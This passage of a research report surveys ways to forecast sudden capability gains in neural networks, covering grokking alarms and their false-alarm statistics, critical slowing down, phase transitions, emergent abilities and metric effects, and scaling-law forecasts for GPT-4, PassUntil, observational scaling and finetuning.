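On one set of arithmetic runs, Howe found no alarm that could keep false alarms to 5%. Some blocked runs had formed the structure needed for the task but still couldn't generalise, and they showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking. Learning the wrong structure can also block grokking. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) added a training objective that grouped numbers by size, which doesn't help with modular arithmetic, and only 1 of 15 runs generalised. A monitor that tracked only increasing order inside the network could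 wrongly flag such a run as about to grok.

Another signal initially had the longest lead in the study, 34,200 steps, and needed no knowledge of the task. But it failed a follow-up test on new runs, where it produced false alarms. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the changes made to training, not the approach of grokking.

### How much 33 blocked runs can establish

Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked language-model runs, using the combined alarm where the simple one fails. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. If the alarm misfired in a fraction $f$ of such runs, the chance of seeing no misfires in 33 would be $(1-f)^{33}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 8.7%. For the trap language alone, with 10 blocked runs, the limit is about 26%.

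At a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, an alarm that detected all 20 transitions in the earlier example would also give about 85 false alarms, so about 19% of its warnings would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 blocked runs with no false alarms. These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble those in which developers will use the alarm.

This single-author preprint covers only one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe recorded each prediction in a public code repository before the relevant runs and reported many that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. But no outside registry held the predictions, and there seems to be no independent replication or published criticism yet. A replication would need little computing power, since Howe did all the work on one consumer graphics card. Howe's blind tests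 changed only one or two settings at a time, so a replication could change more at once.

### Developers with a single large run

A company that trains one frontier model at a time can't measure a false-alarm rate this way. If the alarm sounds and the ability appears, the company learns nothing about false alarms. If the ability doesn't appear, the company has only one possible false alarm, because the ability might still have appeared with more training.

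The company could treat each ability in the run as a separate case, and count as false any alarm for an ability that never appeared. It would need a known early sign for each ability. The cases also wouldn't be independent, because an unusual learning rate or a change in the data could affect many alarms at once.

Blocked runs would be a better control, and Howe considers a library of them the most useful thing developers could take from the study. Developers could in principle create such runs at any scale by removing the training data that rewards an ability. This is straightforward for copying, where they would remove repetition. It is much harder to identify the texts that reward deception, and removing a large share of the data would also change the model in other ways.

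The other obstacle is the amount of compute required. Even if each blocked run used only 1% of the compute of a frontier run, 33 of them would together use a third as much as the frontier run. The company would then have to assume that the rate measured on the smaller models also holds for the large one. Howe's results give little support for that assumption, since changes in the learning rate alone made the original forecast fail. Howe recommends retesting an alarm after any change that could affect how quickly a model learns.

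## Are some transitions impossible to foresee?

Some transitions give no sign beforehand in the system's behaviour, because chance triggers them. It is still unclear how many sudden gains in neural networks are of this kind. Howe's alarm works for one ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Ecologists and climate scientists, who often don't know the mechanism behind a coming collapse, have looked for a warning sign that would work in many different systems.

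### Critical slowing down

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show the same signs as they approach a tipping point. The best-studied sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

In *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, Hagstrom and Levin (2021) explain critical transitions with a ball in a valley. Random knocks push the ball up the sides, and the slope brings it back. If the valley slowly flattens, the pull towards the bottom weakens and the ball takes longer to return. Once the valley disappears, the ball rolls into another one and stays there, even if the first valley returns.

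In the simplest model, $x$ is the ball's distance from the bottom and $k$ is the strength of the pull:

$$dx=-k\,x\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

The last term stands for random knocks of strength $\sigma$. After a single knock, the distance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-kt}$, so the recovery time is $1/k$. Under constant knocks, the variance of the ball's position is $\sigma^2/2k$, and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is $e^{-k}$. If the pull falls to a tenth of its strength, all three rise:

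| Pull | Recovery time | Variance (with $\sigma=1$) | Correlation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |

According to *Learning from the past* (2024), Scheffer and colleagues proposed monitoring a system's variance and correlation. Observers can calculate both from a record of ordinary fluctuations, without disturbing the system or knowing how it works.

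Warning signs have appeared in experiments. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews studies in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. Researchers also added a predator to a lake, using a neighbouring lake as the control, and warning signs appeared before the lake suddenly changed.

### Jumps between two stable states

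Physicists distinguish two kinds of phase transition. In a second-order transition, the system's state changes continuously, as when a magnet loses its magnetism on heating. One valley flattens and changes shape, so the system slows down as it approaches the transition. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the system jumps between two separate valleys. The transition point is where the second valley becomes as deep as the first. The first valley doesn't flatten at that point, so the system doesn't slow down. The Bayesian learner in the free energy argument switches solutions through a first-order transition.

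Hagstrom and Levin noted that many real tipping points resemble first-order transitions, because they are abrupt and hard to reverse, yet the standard warning signs are those of second-order transitions. They argue that when the second valley becomes deeper, real systems often stay in the first, which is then metastable (stable against small disturbances only), until it disappears. The system does slow down as it approaches the point where the valley disappears, called the spinodal point.

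A landscape with two valleys shows the difference. Let the height at position $x$ be $x^4/4-x^2/2-hx$, where $h$ is a tilt that slowly increases, and let the ball start in the left valley:

| Tilt $h$ | Deeper valley | Pull in the left valley | Height of the ridge to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | left | 2.80 | 0.62 |
| 0 | equal | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | right | 0.86 | 0.025 |
| 0.38 | right | 0.19 | 0.0003 |
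| 0.385 | right | 0 | 0 |

The first-order transition point is at a tilt of 0, where the pull is still strong, and the spinodal point is at 0.385. Between the two, a large enough knock can carry the ball over the ridge at any time. As the tilt rises from 0 to 0.3, the ridge loses 90% of its height, while the variance only slightly more than doubles. A noisy system may therefore jump before an observer can tell the slowing down from ordinary variation.

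Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this answer in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*. They trained a neural network to recognise approaching transitions in simulations of a magnet in which a parameter changed steadily. On new simulations, it correctly classified 96% of first-order cases and over 99% of second-order ones, and it remained highly accurate up to nearly 150 time steps before the transition. On abrupt shifts in four climate models, its ranking scores (AUROC) ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Dylewsky and colleagues suggest that many of those shifts had no slowing down to detect.

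### Missing signs, false signs and the selection error

Slowing down can be absent before a transition, or occur when no transition follows. In one model that Boettiger and colleagues review, a prey population's variance falls as predation pushes the population towards extinction. In another, a small increase in environmental noise wipes out the top predator in a food chain, with no earlier change in any species' variance. A sudden outside shock or a chance event inside the system can also cause a transition without prior slowing down. Conversely, variance and correlation both rise in a model where prey numbers respond smoothly to predators and never collapse.

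Whether warning signs appear also depends on what is measured. In a model with young animals, adults and predators, the signs appeared only in the number of young, and only when the random disturbances affected the young alone.

Much of the evidence also has a selection error, because researchers often test warning signs on systems they already know to have collapsed. If variance rose before 80 out of 100 known collapses, that doesn't show how often rising variance leads to collapse, because the sample leaves out every system in which variance rose and no collapse followed. Hagstrom and Levin, and Dylewsky and colleagues, call this the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom mistake of confusing the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a matching person is innocent. Golwala's alarm was tested only on runs that grokked, so the test doesn't show how often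 the alarm goes off when no grokking follows.

Jumps caused by chance make the error worse. A ball that has just crossed a ridge must have climbed towards it first, so its last few recorded positions drift in one direction. The drift raises both variance and correlation, even if the pull never weakened. Someone who examined only the systems that jumped could mistake the drift for slowing down.

### Which kind of transition is grokking?

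Theorists disagree about whether grokking is a first-order transition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue that it is in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They studied two-layer networks trained on modular addition and on imitating a simple "teacher" function. Training included added noise and ran until the networks' statistics settled. With little data, each neuron's weights fluctuate around a state unrelated to the teacher. Past a threshold, some neurons jump to a state aligned with the teacher while others do not, much as droplets form in a vapour. With more data, all the neurons align.

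Rubin and colleagues could calculate where the change begins. For the teacher task it depends on

$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of inputs, $N$ the number of neurons, $\sigma_a$ the scale of the output weights and $\sigma$ the noise. In the case they worked out, the threshold is about 30.2. A network at a quarter of that value would reach it with twice as many examples. A good enough theory can therefore predict a first-order transition that gives no warning sign. But this theory predicts how much data the network needs, not the training step at which it will generalise.

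Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reject the first-order account. They estimated how many weight settings of a one-layer transformer produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy. If the transition were first-order, they would expect a scarcity of settings between memorising and generalising, which they call an entropy barrier, but they found none. They compare memorisation to the rapid cooling of a liquid into glass, and grokking to the glass's slow settling into a more stable arrangement. If they are right, the network moves towards generalising gradually, without needing a chance jump, and a progress measure could track that movement.

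In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues tested for a phase transition in networks learning modular addition by varying the prime modulus and the share of examples used for training. They trained 50 networks with different seeds in each setting, for a total of about 6,500 networks in the first round and 3,300 in the second. After training, they measured how strongly each network's internal activity was concentrated in its five main directions.

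Networks trained with different primes changed behaviour at about the same share of examples, roughly 39% in the first round and 42% in the second. The variance between seeds peaked near this boundary, and the peak kept growing with the prime. In a smooth change, it would have levelled off. Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is first-order. One statistic suggested that it was for the two largest primes, but the seeds formed a single cluster, and a first-order transition should produce two.

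The growing variance resembles a warning sign that ecologists use, but it appears across finished runs as the amount of data changes. A developer would need dozens of runs at each amount of data to see it, and it would not help them tell when the transition happens in any one run.

### Looking for slowing down during training

A direct test would be to disturb the weights at a checkpoint, continue training alongside an undisturbed copy, and measure how long the two take to behave alike again. Slowing down would make this recovery time grow along the plateau. The closest result so far is from Wang, Ying and Kanamori, who found that noise in the weights did more damage in some stretches of training than in others. They measured the size of the damage but not the recovery time.

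Wang, who studies gradient disturbances, suggests that grokking may be a temporary critical state, in which small disturbances can set off large cascades. That would be a reason to expect warning signs, but the evidence comes from comparing networks of several sizes, not from watching one network recover from a disturbance.

Even a careful test could miss the effect. Many weights have little or no influence on the loss, so training never corrects a disturbance in those directions, and it persists at every stage. Researchers would have to disturb the network in the direction that is about to become unstable, and they usually don't know which direction that is.

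Watching ordinary fluctuations has other problems. Sevinchan, Roesch and Fan (2026) note in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* that indicators such as rising variance tend to fail when data are limited and the noise is correlated. Published checkpoints are also far apart. If a model recovers from a disturbance in 50 steps and its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is practically zero. If recovery took ten times as long, the correlation would rise only to 0.14.

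The ecological theory also assumes that an outside condition, such as rainfall, changes slowly while the system stays close to equilibrium. In training, the weights are changing, often while outside conditions stay fixed. Rising variance could therefore mean only that the network is learning faster.

### Escapes triggered by noise

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that a network groks when noise from training on small random batches of examples knocks it out of a metastable state. They tested this on a network with 170 weights and no nonlinear parts, whose loss landscape they could calculate exactly. The network had two features of the data to learn.

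The network learned both features in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it in a state that captured only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. When it started in a state that captured neither, it took more than 10,000 epochs.

The average escape time $\tau$ followed a law that chemists use for reaction rates:

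$$\ln\tau=\ln\tau_0+\frac{\Delta E}{T},\qquad T\propto\frac{\text{learning rate}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Here $\tau_0$ is a constant and $\Delta E$ is the effective height of the barrier. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes the noise stronger and the wait shorter. The law fitted escape times over a tenfold range of learning rates, with an $R^2$ of 0.991.

A developer who had measured this relationship could forecast the average wait, but a single run would be much harder to predict. In the standard theory of such escapes, the chance of escape per epoch is constant, so a network that has spent 5,000 epochs on the plateau is no closer to escaping than one that has just reached it. With an average wait of 5,500 epochs, a 90% interval for the escape would run from about epoch 280 to epoch 16,500, and watching the plateau would not narrow it.

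Ersoy and Wiesner had to place their networks in the trap because randomly initialized networks avoided it. They showed that noise can produce a delay like the one seen in grokking, but not that it causes grokking in ordinary training.

The spread of transition times can help show whether a run has the same chance of transitioning at every step. If so, about 1% of runs would finish within the first 1% of the average time. Barak and colleagues saw nothing like that in a million runs on sparse parity. All 30 of Howe's main runs learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. With a constant chance and an average wait of 6,500 steps, only about 10% would have done so in that range. Those two transitions therefore look like the end of a gradual process. Xu's SCAN runs are harder to classify because the seed alone could change the time to grokking fourfold.

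### When runs fall into two clusters

Chance can also determine whether a model gains an ability at all. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, training runs split into successes and failures, and this split appeared abruptly as the networks grew. No one-layer network learned the general method, however wide, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. It took larger networks for most runs to succeed, so someone training one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

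Strict scoring could have created the clusters, because an answer with one wrong digit counted as a failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes smoothly, and still found the two clusters.

They found a similar split in a language model. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and made 80 copies with new random weights in the last attention layer and output layer. They trained the copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter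 version consistently reached that score with only 10% exam questions in the mix.

The failed copies mostly hadn't relearned how to answer in the required format, so the ability being tested was modest. The copies also shared nearly all their starting weights, so they are a poor substitute for separate training runs. Still, their training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer watching the loss would have seen no sign of the split.

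Averaging scores over training runs can also hide a transition. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Scores for the three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had succeeded, both groups would have averaged about 70%. For a dangerous ability, however, the forecast for the three-layer group would be a partial ability in every model, and the forecast for the six-layer group would be a 70% chance that a model has the full ability.

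### Before the run and during it

A transition that is unpredictable before a run may become predictable during it. Before training, a developer who knows that 70 of 100 similar runs succeeded can forecast a 70% chance for the next one, and looking at the seed usually doesn't improve that forecast. During training, the runs' weights begin to differ in ways that can help predict the transition. Howe's alarm, for example, could predict when the transition would happen in individual runs that differed only in their seed.

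The seed determines even the noise in training, because it fixes the order of the examples. An exact repeat of the run would therefore produce the same transition at the same step. A jump triggered by noise still can't be foreseen from a checkpoint, because it depends on the order of the examples still to come.

Researchers could measure how much a checkpoint already determines the timing of a transition by training several copies of a checkpoint from the plateau, each on the remaining data in a different order. If all the copies made the transition at about the same step, the weights would already contain information about the timing, and some indicator might find it. If their times varied as widely as those of new runs, no indicator computed from that checkpoint could predict precisely when the transition would happen. For sparse parity, the time to success depended mainly on the starting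 weights, so the copies should make the transition at nearly the same step.

This experiment takes little compute for small networks. For a frontier model, training 20 copies for a further 5% of the run would use as much compute as the whole run, and the transition might not occur during that extra training.

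## How far ahead can smaller models show what larger ones will do?

Developers can use smaller models to forecast a much larger model's ability at a task if the smaller ones already have a little of that ability. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Forecasting is much harder when the smaller models do no better than guessing. Researchers have used one method for such cases to forecast only two to four times ahead in compute. Unlike signals from within a training run, these forecasts are available before developers pay to train the large model.

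### How scoring can create a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance and then rose well above it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Flat results across model sizes misled GPT-3's developers about Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much training compute, later did better than guessing.

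Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is $L$ tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and that errors are independent. If the evaluator accepts only a perfect answer, the model succeeds with probability

$$p^L$$

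For a ten-token answer, a steady improvement on each token produces a steep rise in perfect answers:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

An evaluator who counted wrong tokens would see gradual progress in the same outputs. A small test can also make a model look as if it lacks an ability entirely. A model that gives a perfect answer 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

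Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. As the models grew, accuracy on four- or five-digit answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. But they tested only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, so they could have missed a fairly abrupt change in that gap.

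They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under just two metrics, one that accepts only an exact match and one that gives a point if the model puts the most probability on the right option. That percentage is weaker evidence without the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics. Google's LaMDA models provided more direct evidence. Their jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. The researchers also produced new jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

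### What a smoother metric leaves unsolved

A smoother metric helps a forecaster only if its curve can be extrapolated accurately, and a scoring rule that requires every token to be correct magnifies any error. If a forecaster predicts 92% accuracy per token and the larger model reaches 95%, the forecast is that 43% of ten-token answers will be fully correct, when the actual figure is 60%. For 100-token answers, an increase from 98% to 99% per token raises the share of fully correct answers from 13% to 37%.

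Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell in small models while the scores stayed near chance. This showed that the models were making progress the scores didn't measure, but it didn't let the researchers predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option or with the Brier score. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found that the jump on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge,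 remained under a probability-based metric.

The scoring explanation therefore covers some cases but not all, as Barez and colleagues also conclude. They point to sharp changes within single training runs, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The two clusters of training runs that Zhao and colleagues found also remained under a continuous metric. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that the dispute has focused too much on benchmark curves. They propose asking instead whether a new internal mechanism explains the ability. They note that researchers haven't checked this for most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue.

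For a forecaster, whether the score people care about is predictable matters more than whether a jump is "real." A developer who wants to know when a model will write working programs can't simply switch to counting correct tokens, because a single wrong token may stop a program from running.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to smaller models' loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data:

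$$L(C)=aC^b+c$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results, and reports that the prediction closely matched the final loss.

The second forecast was about an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model passes a problem if its program works. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

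$$-\text{average}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, made before training was complete and based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The 15 hardest problems were set aside, and the rest were divided into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

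This is a long way to look ahead, but the method only works if every smaller model in the fit can solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI left out the hardest problems because it couldn't estimate their pass rates. Forecasting those would have meant predicting a rise from almost nothing, which is the kind of forecast that matters most for warnings.

The average logarithm of the pass rates also differs from the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another every time, its average pass rate is about 50%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. Two models with the same average logarithm can therefore solve quite different shares of the problems.

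Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and training method. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong direction.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

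Some models that seem unable to do a task succeed at it once in many thousands of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such low success rates with a method called PassUntil. A model answers a question repeatedly until it has succeeded $r$ times, usually once or twice. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they could detect rates as low as about one in 100,000.

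To extrapolate these rates, they combined the scaling law for the loss with the multiplication of token probabilities. If the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size $N$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(N)=e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

$$\log\big(-\log P\big)=\log c-\alpha\log N$$

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of the largest. They made one forecast by fitting a single line to the average score, and another by fitting a separate curve to each question and using the loss on the right answer to help with the hardest ones.

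| Test and model series | Actual score | Error with one line | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the error of 0.05%, but the other three forecasts are a better guide to the error a user could expect. The largest model also had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next, and used about 2.6 times as much compute because they trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter. No score exceeded 6%, so the experiment shows that researchers can track progress while scores are near zero, but it doesn't test whether the same line predicts the later rise to competence.

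Another group of eight tasks tests whether a model can pick up unusual patterns from a few examples in its input. On five of them, success grew faster with model size than the law predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded even in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge the trend.

A common explanation for sudden gains is that the model must get every step of a long task right. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows their law, the whole task improves more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step limits it. They suggest that models may instead contain two circuits that can solve the same task, one of which works poorly in small models but improves faster with size.

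An invented example shows the danger for a forecaster. Let $N$ be model size relative to the smallest model. One circuit succeeds with probability $e^{-10N^{-0.1}}$ and the other with probability $e^{-40N^{-0.5}}$:

| Relative size | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 28% |

In the two smallest models, almost every success comes from the first circuit. Extending that trend would give a predicted score of 0.7% for the largest model, which would actually score at least 28%. More attempts per question would make the early measurements more precise but wouldn't correct the forecast. The two-circuit curve fitted the data better than the original law, although Hu and colleagues describe their check as superficial and didn't look for the circuits inside the models.

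PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide a tiny real success rate.

### Predicting hard tests from easier ones

Training a series of models is expensive, and most published series contain only three to five sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 existing public models instead.

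Families of models differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues related compute to a small set of capability scores, and those scores to test results. To find these scores, they collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and looked for the combinations of results that varied most from model to model. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming.

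If $S$ stands for a model's capability scores, $f$ for its family and $E$ for its error rate on a harder test, the law has two parts:

$$S\approx\theta_f\log C+\nu_f,\qquad \log\frac{E}{1-E}\approx\beta^\top S+\alpha$$

In the first part, capabilities rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, at a rate $\theta_f$ and from a starting level $\nu_f$ that depend on the model family. In the second, the odds of passing the harder test depend on capabilities in the same way for every family. A steady gain in capabilities can therefore look like a jump on the harder test. If each step in capabilities multiplies the odds of passing by ten, a model that starts with a 1% chance of passing rises to 9%, then 50%, then 91%.

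Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed this S-shaped curve, and that models weaker than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version were enough to predict them. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks. Programming ability contributed most to that forecast. They published their fitted laws in advance so that the laws could be tested against later models.

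The GPT-4 result gives less advance warning than it seems to. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's compute, so Ruan and colleagues had to predict its scores as an agent from its own scores on simpler tests. This method would help a developer decide which expensive or dangerous tests to run first on a finished model. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, the developer would also have to predict its capability scores from compute, which requires earlier models from the same family.

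An S-shaped curve is also hard to extend from its flat lower end. If the weaker models score zero on a 100-question test, their true success rate might be 1% or 0.001%, and those rates lead to very different estimates of how much larger a model must be to do the task well.

### Finetuning models that still fail

Snell and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which every available model still does no better than chance. They finetuned models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The finetuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of pretraining (the original training on general text) than models that saw only a few examples in their prompts. Adding more finetuning examples made this happen even earlier.

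The researchers aren't sure why finetuning moves the threshold. It might bring forward an internal change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it might bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't show when prompted. When they tried other ways of moving the threshold, they found that updating the model's weights was an important factor, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

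The method needs only the pattern. Snell and colleagues measured progress in pretraining by the loss $L$ and described performance with a bent line:

$$\text{performance}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

While the loss is above $E$, performance stays at the floor $B$. Once the loss falls below $E$, performance rises in a straight line with slope $A$, so $E$ is the point of emergence. They then modelled how this point moves with the number of finetuning examples, $D$:

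$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

Here $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. To predict when an ordinary prompted model will succeed, they reduced $D$ to the few examples in the prompt.

Suppose a capability appears at a loss of 2.15 after finetuning on 8,000 examples, 2.05 after 1,000 and 1.99 after 300. If this threshold changes linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, it will be about 1.8 for a prompt with five examples. A model with a loss of 1.9 would still fail when prompted, but a developer could estimate how much further its loss must fall. The smallest finetuning sets are often the most informative because they are closest to the prompted case.

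Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model to make the forecasts and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to check them. They could use checkpoints from one run instead of models of many sizes because different-sized models with the same pretraining loss performed similarly, both before and after finetuning.

The four tests were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The researchers counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual threshold, and all four predictions met this criterion.

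They then removed the best checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still have worked. They divided the compute of the first model past the threshold by the compute of the strongest model in the earliest successful forecast:

| Test | How far ahead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These figures are somewhat generous because Snell and colleagues chose the earliest successful forecast after seeing the answer. On GSM8K, a forecast that used more compute than the earliest success narrowly missed, and a later one succeeded again. Someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which of these to trust. Also, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had just passed the GSM8K threshold, although their scores were under 3%, about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

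The tests also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because Snell and colleagues chose four abilities that the larger models were known to have.

Llama 2 models, including the largest at 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the difficult programming problems in the APPS test. The method predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range from 250 to 500 billion, but the researchers couldn't check this forecast. The predicted loss threshold was only 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats, which would count as a success, could correspond to an almost threefold difference in model size.

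Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their method forecasts across a much smaller increase in compute than the thousandfold increase in the GPT-4 report. The forecasting problems were different, though, because OpenAI's smaller models could already solve the programming problems occasionally, whereas the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA performed close to chance. The method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, because finetuning on a limited set of examples often does little to improve general ability. It also requires a test and training examples for the ability being forecast.

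### A common order of learning

Models may also learn skills in a predictable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ten models from four open families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 that chain simple tasks together, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

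Models in every family learned copying first, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning late. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.81 means that two models learn a random pair of tasks in the same order about four times out of five. The agreement held even between models trained mainly on code and models trained mainly on ordinary text.

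Part of the agreement may reflect how hard the tasks are more than when models learn them, because Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks that a model never learned joint last. The agreement was also much weaker when they defined success as reaching a share of each model's own best score. A weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being able to do the task.

Models usually passed the threshold on a chained task no earlier than on its parts, but 22 of 76 cases were exceptions. In 19 of these, the model passed on the chained task before it passed on one of the parts, and in the other three it did so before passing on either part. Anyone who waited for a model to pass on both parts before expecting it to pass on the chained task would have been late in those 22 cases.

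Liu and colleagues suggest using the order as a schedule to check whether a new model's development is ahead or behind, but they haven't tested this. A developer can use a shared order to predict which skills are likely to come next, but not how many tokens or how much compute they will take. The schedule also includes only skills that earlier models have learned. It might still help developers notice an unusual run, such as one in which difficult reasoning appears before simple skills that normally precede it.

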